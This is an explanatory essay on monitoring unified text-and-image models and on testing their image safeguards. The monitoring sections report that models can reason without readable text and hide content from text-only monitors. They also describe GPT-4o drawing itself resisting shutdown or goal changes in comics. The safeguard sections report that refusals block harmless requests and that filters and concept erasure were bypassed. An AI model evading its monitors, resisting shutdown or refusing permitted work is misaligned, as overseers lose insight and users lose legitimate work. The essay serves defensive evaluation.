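Researchers have since applied the idea to harder problems. In *Reversing the Flow* (2026), a unified model draws an enhanced version of the user's picture and then answers using both pictures. For *VBVR-Pro* (2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues wrote programs that generate 300 kinds of visual puzzle, including mazes and sudoku, and trained models on 250 of them. After this training, SenseNova-U1 scored 0.81 out of 1 on familiar kinds of puzzle but only 0.46 on new ones. Google's Nano Banana Pro, without this training, scored 0.48 and 0.65 on the same two sets. In one example, a video model rotated a block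 by 180 degrees, but the trained SenseNova-U1 failed to do so.

The room puzzle follows *How and What to Imagine?*, in which Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL on about 8,000 questions about computer-generated rooms. On five benchmarks of real scenes, BAGEL averaged 35.1% when trained to answer directly, 32.7% when trained to reason in text first, and 37.6% when trained to draw a panorama first. The quality of the panoramas seems to limit the gain. Correct panoramas raised a separate vision-language model's accuracy on room puzzles by 10.8 percentage points, but panoramas drawn by BAGEL made no overall difference to that model's accuracy.

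### Whether changing the picture changes the answer

Here, an intermediate image counts as faithful if changing or removing it changes the answer. Few researchers have tested this on unified models that generate their own images.

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They let BAGEL draw its panorama as usual, then blocked the answer's attention to it. In a model given ordinary training, this hardly changed accuracy, so the answers mostly didn't depend on the panorama. BAGEL had learned both to draw a panorama and to answer the question, but nothing in its training required it to use the panorama when answering.

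The team's remedy is a training method called View Dropout. During training, the model can use both full photos to draw the panorama, but half of one photo is hidden when it answers, so it has to get the missing information from the panorama. After this training, blocking the panorama lowered accuracy on three of four benchmarks, and the average score on real scenes rose from 37.6% to 40.0%. A developer who wants to monitor intermediate images could use the same method to make the model's answers depend on them, although it doesn't make the images more accurate.

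Attention is a poor substitute for this test because it can be high even when the model makes little use of a picture. On one benchmark, the panorama received 63.6% of the answer's attention to images after ordinary training, when the model barely used it, and 65.2% after View Dropout.

Xu and colleagues got a very different result with SenseNova-U1, whose final answers in their puzzles are themselves pictures. They changed its intermediate steps while it was working:

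| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.638 |
| Intermediate text removed | 0.533 |
| Intermediate text contradicted, such as "left" changed to "right" | 0.530 |
| Intermediate image covered in noise | 0.190 |
| Intermediate image removed | 0.099 |

The intermediate images clearly matter more than the text here, but the size of the drop may overstate their importance. The model always had an intact image at that point during training, so a missing or noisy one may confuse it even when the content isn't essential. A better test would swap in a clean picture with one meaningful difference, such as a maze with the marker moved to another square, and check whether the rest of the solution follows from the new position.

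The same team also trained a version with meaningless placeholders instead of reasoning text, and it scored 0.629, almost as high as the original. This is the most worrying result for anyone who monitors only text, because the model could solve the puzzles without any readable reasoning. It is less surprising given that another model had written the original reasoning text to describe solution steps that the pictures already showed.

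The two studies are compatible. In the room puzzles, BAGEL could get most answers directly from the photos, and it scored 81% on the computer-generated rooms without drawing anything. In a maze, each picture records the model's progress, and the next step continues from there. Whether an intermediate image is faithful therefore depends on the task and the training, so a result for one model can't replace a test of another.

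Tests on models that can read images but not generate them have also given mixed results. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) examined two models that reason with image steps, and found that altering those steps affected the answers much less than altering the text did. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5, request image edits, such as highlighting an object, which an outside program then drew. Wrong edits changed 33% to 54% of the answers, depending on the model, though some answers would probably have changed on a second run anyway. A model can also depend on a picture without benefiting from it, since correct edits often didn't help. GPT-5.5 scored 44.6% with correct edits and 50.2% with text reasoning alone.

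### What pictures add to monitoring and what they take away

A picture can show part of a plan that the text leaves out. If a robot's written plan is "take the shortest route", the drawn route may be the only sign that the robot will cross a room the user marked as private. Pictures may also contain things that the model can't describe in words, as Aerni and colleagues found with film posters.

A monitor could also use unfinished images to see options the model rejected, which its written reasoning may not mention. When Xu and colleagues decoded SenseNova-U1's images partway through denoising, they saw several possible routes through a maze before the model settled on one.

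A model can put content, including ordinary writing, in pictures that a text-only monitor doesn't check. Adding a vision-language model as a second monitor helps only to the extent that it reads pictures accurately. When Xu and colleagues had such models grade videos of solved puzzles, GPT-5.5 agreed with 54% of human votes, compared with a ceiling of 77% set by disagreements among people. When the models graded the same videos again, they changed their scores on 55% to 93% of the videos. Judging whether a drawn plan is dangerous is a different task, but it also depends on small details.

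Image features that are never decoded into a picture are even harder to monitor. A 2025 survey, *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, separates models that reason through readable images from those that manipulate internal features. Li and colleagues, in their work on invented facts, mention LatentUM, a model that manipulates internal features. A developer could try to decode such features into pictures, but the pictures might leave out the information the model uses. Readable images are clearly better for monitoring, especially after a test has shown that the model's answers depend on them.

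### Attitudes in pictures and in text

A model may also express different attitudes in pictures and in text. *Show, not tell: GPT-4o is more opinionated in images than in text*, an exploratory study from 2025, asked GPT-4o about itself, including how it would react if OpenAI tried to change its goals or shut it down. The researchers asked for some answers as pictures, often comics, and others as text. They judged by hand whether the pictures expressed something that the text did not, such as sadness or resistance, and tried to count doubtful cases as no difference. GPT-4o more readily showed itself resisting new goals and being upset about a shutdown in pictures than in text.

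The rival explanation is that GPT-4o was copying the conventions of comics. A comic needs a conflict, and fictional robots rarely accept being switched off. Another possibility is that OpenAI trained the model to answer calmly about itself in text, but less so in pictures. A tester could separate the effect of the comic form from that of the medium (text or pictures) by varying each independently. The percentages below are invented and show how often the answers would express resistance in each case.

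| Request | If the comic form is responsible | If the medium is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A plain text answer | 5% | 5% |
| A written script for a comic | 60% | 10% |
| A picture of a sign with the answer on it | 8% | 55% |
| A comic | 62% | 60% |

The tester should also ask for comics about someone else, such as an accountant whose employer wants to change her job. If the accountant resists as often as GPT-4o does, the comics probably provide little evidence about the model in particular.

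Neither outcome would show that GPT-4o has feelings or would resist a shutdown. I think the comic explanation is more likely because it requires no special assumptions about the model. Still, a developer who checks a model's stated attitudes only in text would miss a difference like this, whatever its cause.

### What a developer can log, sample and test today

Developers can start by saving the intermediate images, in order, with the text and actions around them. Images stored as discrete tokens take up very little space. Anole uses 1,024 tokens per image from a codebook of 8,192 entries, so each token takes 13 bits, an image takes about 1.7 kilobytes, and a million images take about 1.7 gigabytes. With flow matching, developers can save the finished picture and a few decoded versions from earlier denoising steps. Because users' photos may reappear in these images, the logs need the same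 privacy limits as the uploads.

People should then review both the cases that automatic monitors flag and a random sample, which can reveal problems the monitors miss. If a problem affects 1% of the logged tasks, a random sample of 300 tasks has a 95% chance of including at least one case.

Developers should also test whether the intermediate images are faithful. The table shows a plan for 200 room puzzles, with invented results.

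| What the model has when it answers | What the condition measures | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| The same panorama again | Ordinary variation between runs | 6% |
| The panorama, redrawn with the same content | Effects of the editing itself | 8% |
| The panorama with one chair added | Whether the answer follows the picture | 55% |
| No panorama | Whether the model needs the picture | 12% |

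In this example, adding the chair changes the answer more often than redrawing alone does, by 47 percentage points. The panorama therefore affects the model's answers, even though the model can usually answer without it. The tester should also check that the changed answers are higher by exactly one. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used a control similar to the redrawn panorama, in which an image editor reproduced pictures with instructions to preserve their content.

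The program has to swap the pictures while the model is working. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) explains that replaying an old transcript with new pictures isn't a reliable test, because the transcript's text may already describe the original picture and the model can take its answer from that description.

Finally, developers can test the monitor on tasks with known problems, some visible only in the text, some only in an intermediate image, and some only by comparing the two. They should include harmless tasks to measure false alarms. They should also run the monitor once with the text alone and once with both text and images. If the monitor catches few of the image-only problems even when it has the images, people will have to review more of the images themselves.

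## Choosing safeguards for a model that writes and draws

Besides monitoring a model's reasoning, developers can filter the training data, train the model to decline some requests, check what users send and what the model draws, label the results, and suspend accounts. OpenAI reports on such measures in the system cards on its *Deployment safety* page, which include one for Images 2.6. Its cards for GPT-4o's image generation, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 give failure rates from tests, so readers can see what each safeguard adds.

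### Filtering the training data

Models are worse at drawing things that weren't in their training data. For Images 2.5, OpenAI used safety classifiers to keep explicit and other harmful material out of the training data, and separate filters to reduce personal information. The card doesn't give the share of harmful material that got through.

Filtering only the images in a unified model's training data is not enough, because the model can also draw what it learned from text. If a developer removes diagrams of a weapon but keeps written descriptions of its parts, the model might write out a description and then draw from it, much as BAGEL scores higher on WISE when it reasons in writing before drawing. The developer therefore has to filter text and images for the same subjects.

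Even a perfect filter on the training data can't stop the model from combining harmless things, such as a photo of a private citizen and an arrest scene, into something harmful. Filtering should work best against specialised knowledge that a user can't easily supply.

### Training the model to refuse or redirect

A model can decline to draw only if it can choose to write instead, and most of the open models that Peng and colleagues tested can't make that choice. Once a developer adds this ability, they can train the model on harmful drawing requests paired with written refusals, and on similar but harmless requests paired with pictures. The examples should include requests to edit images, requests to combine photos, and requests made late in a conversation.

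In a coupled model, this training affects only the language half, so the image generator will still draw whatever the vectors describe if someone calls it directly.

Another approach is to train the model to draw something safe instead of refusing, as OpenAI did for the thinking mode of Images 2.0. If asked for a realistic photo of a real politician in handcuffs, such a model might draw a politician who doesn't resemble any real person. On prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 22.0% of the pictures from the ordinary mode broke OpenAI's rules before filtering, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the drop to the training, but thinking mode also adds reasoning and web search, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training contributed. The test also didn't measure usefulness, so a model that drew blander pictures than users asked for, even when the request was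 harmless, would have scored just as well.

Researchers have also tried to remove a subject from an image generator's weights. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that prompts for a subject such as nudity no longer produced it, while other subjects changed little. Later that year, Pham and colleagues showed in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* that specially trained inputs could bring erased subjects back without changing the weights. The fine-tuning had mostly cut the link between the words and the picture. Similarly, in Aerni and colleagues' experiment, refusal training on a subject's usual name often failed to cover a rare one.

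### Checking the prompt and the uploaded pictures

The simplest check on an upload compares it with known illegal images. OpenAI does this for GPT-4o with software from Thorn, a child-safety organisation. It reports confirmed matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and bans the account. Matching can't find new material, so detecting that requires classifiers, which estimate what a picture shows.

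Classifiers make errors in both directions. When GPT-4o's image generation launched, OpenAI didn't allow edits to realistic photos of children, and it built a classifier to recognise children in photos. In a test on almost 4,000 pictures, it found 97% of the children but labelled only 77.6% of the adults correctly. It recognised 99% of realistic people as people, so it must have mistaken about a fifth of the adults for children. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

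In that test, 80% of the pictures labelled as children really showed children, but children made up more than half of the people in the test. If only 50 of every 1,000 people in uploaded photos were children, the classifier would find about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 190 adults. Four out of five flagged photos would then show an adult, so the classifier could annoy a lot of adults despite its precision in the test.

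OpenAI also analyses the photo and prompt together for Images 2.5 to catch malicious edits, since each can be harmless when the combination is not. With a unified model, the filter also needs the rest of the conversation, including the original uploads, the current picture and all the instructions in between. For example, "Now make it more realistic" can be safe or dangerous depending on what came before. A useful shortcut is to compare the first upload directly with the latest picture, which shows the combined effect of many small edits.

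The Grok scandal shows what can happen when these checks are weak. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X replied to photos of women and asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of the pictures showed children. X first limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, which reduced how many people could misuse it but didn't check what they asked for. It later said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations.

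"Put her in a bikini" may be a reasonable instruction from a clothing shop editing a photo of its own fashion model. The same instruction is abusive if the person hasn't consented, which a filter can't determine from the prompt or the photo. A developer therefore has to choose a rule, such as refusing to sexualise any realistic photo of a person, and accept that it will block some legitimate work.

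### What the chat model's own refusals add

In ChatGPT, the chat model can also decline to start an image. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safeguards with and without these refusals. Some of the test prompts came from red teamers, who are people hired to get around the safeguards. Others came from a program that did the same, and the rest reflected real-world use.

| Test prompts | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with refusals | Harmless requests refused, filters only | Harmless requests refused, with refusals |
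|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red teamers' prompts, the chat model's refusals removed about a third of the unsafe results that had passed the filters, but more than doubled how often harmless requests were refused. This trade-off was clearest for violent, abusive or hateful pictures, where unsafe results fell from 8.6% to 4.8% and refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.3% to 20.5%.

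Most users would notice much less of this, because red teamers' harmless prompts tend to be close to what the rules prohibit. In the real-world scenarios, refusals hardly changed either rate. The 7% of unsafe results in those scenarios does not estimate the rate for ordinary use, because OpenAI picked examples from across its safety categories.

Some of the detailed results rest on little data. The card gives a 99.9% safe rate for instructions for illegal activities, based on 25 of the red teamers' prompts. If each prompt ran once, a single failure would have lowered the rate to 96%, so the figure probably averages repeated runs or graders' scores. Even if all 25 prompts had produced safe results, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

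### Checking the finished picture

A check on the finished picture is especially valuable for a unified model because it doesn't depend on how the user asked for the picture. It covers the combined result of all the edits. It also has to read any writing in the picture, which could include dangerous instructions.

OpenAI tested this danger by asking Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few accurate enough to help. OpenAI then wrote an image version of its biological safety rules and applied it to all inputs and outputs. On 772 test images, its monitor found such material about as reliably as OpenAI's text monitors do, though the card doesn't give the rates. OpenAI concluded that Images 2.5 stayed below its threshold for serious biological risk but kept the protections.

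A filter can have a high average catch rate and still protect some groups of people badly. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It missed images tagged as Black two and a half to four times as often as images of the other groups. If images tagged as Black made up a tenth of a test set and the classifier caught 87% of the rest, its overall rate would still be 84%, which would not reveal the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, since developers of competing classifiers don't publish model cards.

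### How two imperfect filters combine

Suppose one filter misses a share $m_1$ of harmful pictures and another misses $m_2$. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a picture with probability $m_1m_2$. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+\phi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where $\phi$ is the correlation between their mistakes. It is positive when the pictures that fool one filter tend to fool the other.

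The Images 2.0 card has enough detail to check this. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures in the ordinary mode from prompts designed to break its rules, and its automated grader classified 685 of them as violations. The table shows how many of those 685 each check would have caught.

| | Prompt check catches it | Prompt check misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check catches it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
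| Image check misses it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The image check misses 12.7% and the prompt check misses 22.8%. If their errors were independent, both would miss $0.127\times0.228=2.9\%$, or about 20 pictures. Both missed 27 ($\phi\approx0.08$), which is only just more than chance would explain. In thinking mode, independence predicts that both would miss 56 pictures, and they missed 58.

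Independence was therefore a fair approximation here, but a developer can't count on it elsewhere. If the prompt check had also missed every picture that the image check missed, 87 would have got through. Two filters trained on the same examples, or built on the same model, could come much closer to that worst case. People who deliberately look for requests that get past both filters will also find them. The grader may overlook the same kinds of harm as the filters, in which case those pictures aren't among the 685.

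Adding a filter also adds false alarms. If one filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests and another 3%, the pair blocks between 3% and 5%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

The two modes of Images 2.0 also show why catch rates are a poor way to compare systems. Together, the filters caught 96.1% of violations in the ordinary mode and 87.5% in thinking mode, but the share of all pictures that were harmful and got past the filters was almost the same, at 0.87% and 0.84%. Thinking mode produced far fewer violations before filtering, and the ones it did produce were probably subtler.

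### What the results for Images 2.5 add

In September 2026, OpenAI tested both versions of Images 2.5 and Images 2.0 on the same set of adversarial prompts. The table gives results for Sunburst.

| Kind of harm | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
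| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |

Flare showed unsafe pictures 1.41% of the time. None of the differences from Images 2.0 in how often unsafe pictures were shown was statistically significant. In the sexual category, for example, the results are consistent with Sunburst failing one of 193 prompts and Images 2.0 failing four. Images 2.0 also did worse in this comparison than in its own card, presumably because the prompts were different, so failure rates from separate cards aren't comparable.

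Most prompts in the other categories ended in a safe picture, but protection against sexual images depends heavily on blocking, so it fails if someone gets past the filters. In October 2026, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* reported that researchers had bypassed the filters on both companies' recent image models.

The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 no longer include the share of harmless requests that the safeguards refuse. This is a serious omission, since a system that blocked everything would get a perfect safety score. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes GPT Image 2 blocking a picture of two goth aerobics presenters as sexual, even with moderation set to low. One complaint doesn't establish how often this happens, but the error message shows which stage blocked the picture and under which category,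 so developers can count wrongful blocks in their own traffic.

Small error rates matter at OpenAI's scale of 4 billion images a week. Assuming one request per image, if its safeguards wrongly refused 0.7% of requests, as in GPT-4o's real-world test, they would block about 28 million legitimate requests a week.

### Watching accounts as well as requests

Someone whose request fails can reword it and try again. At the 0.87% rate for Images 2.0, 100 independent attempts would have a 58% chance of producing at least one forbidden picture. Filters that judge one request at a time can't do much to stop repeated attempts.

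A limit on blocked attempts can. In the Images 2.0 test, the filters caught 658 violations for every 27 they missed. If an account lost access after five blocked pictures, the chance of getting at least one forbidden picture before then would be

$$1-\left(\frac{658}{685}\right)^5\approx18\%$$

The real chance would be higher for someone who learns from each block or opens several accounts. A strict limit is also hard on heavy users. If the filters wrongly block 0.4% of a designer's harmless requests, the designer will reach five blocks after about 1,250 requests. It would be better to count blocks within a short period and give more weight to serious ones.

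For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated review with human reviewers, adds the image monitor's findings to its other signals of misuse, and suspends some accounts. Combining these signals is important for a unified model because a user could get half of the instructions in text and the other half as a diagram, and neither half might look serious by itself.

### Marks of origin and the law

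Sexual deepfakes and forged documents are risks of every capable image generator. Better lettering makes fake receipts and identity cards more convincing, and better editing makes real photos easier to alter. A unified model mainly adds convenience, since one system can both write a false story and illustrate it.

Developers label pictures mainly in two ways. C2PA is a standard for attaching signed information about a file's origin. This information can be detailed, but a screenshot removes it. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, hides a signal in the pixels, which is harder to remove but carries less information. OpenAI used C2PA for GPT-4o's images, then added an invisible watermark with Images 2.0 and adopted SynthID for Images 2.5. Sharing a watermark lets one company's detector recognise another's pictures. In October 2026, gen-ai.news reported that Google's tool had flagged a photo Donald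 Trump posted of White House restoration work as made or edited with OpenAI's software.

A label may not reveal which part of a photo changed, and a missing label doesn't prove that a picture is real. Labels also don't protect the person in a sexual deepfake, who is harmed even if every viewer knows it is fake. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

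Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. Standard editing aids that don't substantially change the user's material are exempt. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for clearly artistic or satirical work. A unified model's text and images must both be marked, but text is harder to mark because it loses any information attached to the file when it is copied. A developer can also hide a statistical pattern in the choice of words, but rewording weakens it.

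### When the weights are public

Anyone who downloads a model can delete the code that checks prompts, scans pictures and adds watermarks, and has no account that the developer could suspend. Users don't need a hosting company either. According to gen-ai.news, FLUX 3 Image Klein, an ordinary image generator with public weights, runs on consumer graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory.

The only safeguards that remain are those in the weights, from data filtering and safety training. Both can fail if the model is trained further. Even training on harmless data can weaken refusals, and a user who wants to remove refusals can train the model on harmful examples.

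Withholding the ability to draw doesn't work well either. Meta disabled image generation in the version of Chameleon it released in June 2024, but the released weights still held most of what the model had learned about images. Within weeks, other researchers had restored image generation by fine-tuning a small part of the model on about 6,000 pictures, and they published the result as Anole.

Data filtering is probably the most durable protection for an open model, because an attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model. But it can't prevent harmful combinations of ordinary things, which include most deepfakes. A developer should therefore test an open model in the form a determined user could run, without outside filters and after some hostile fine-tuning. A company can tighten the filters on a hosted model after release, but it can't recall weights that people have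 already downloaded.

### A release checklist

Each test should include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, so that a safeguard can't pass by blocking everything. To test safeguards against illegal material, testers need to work with authorised organisations and must never generate examples themselves.

| Safeguard | Test | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Turn off all later safeguards and ask for filtered subjects, with and without written reasoning first | The model draws them accurately |
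| Safety training | With outside filters off, request the same harms in words, pictures, edits and late turns | The model declines in words but draws the picture |
| Prompt and upload checks | Ask for one harmful picture in a single prompt, then split the request between a photo and an instruction, and over several turns | The split requests pass more often |
| Chat model's refusals | Run the same requests with these refusals on and off | Wrongful refusals rise while unsafe output hardly falls |
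| Check on the finished picture | Have people grade random samples of passed and blocked pictures, by kind of harm and by group of people shown | The catch rate is much lower for one kind or group |
| Filters in combination | Count the harmful pictures that every filter misses | The count is well above the product of the separate miss rates |
| Account monitoring | Run one test account that keeps rewording a forbidden request and another that makes thousands of harmless ones | The first gets its picture before suspension, or the second loses access |
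| Marks of origin | Crop, compress and screenshot labelled pictures, and reword labelled text | The detector no longer finds the mark |
| Safeguards in public weights | Remove the outside code and fine-tune a copy on a small budget | Harmful output returns quickly |
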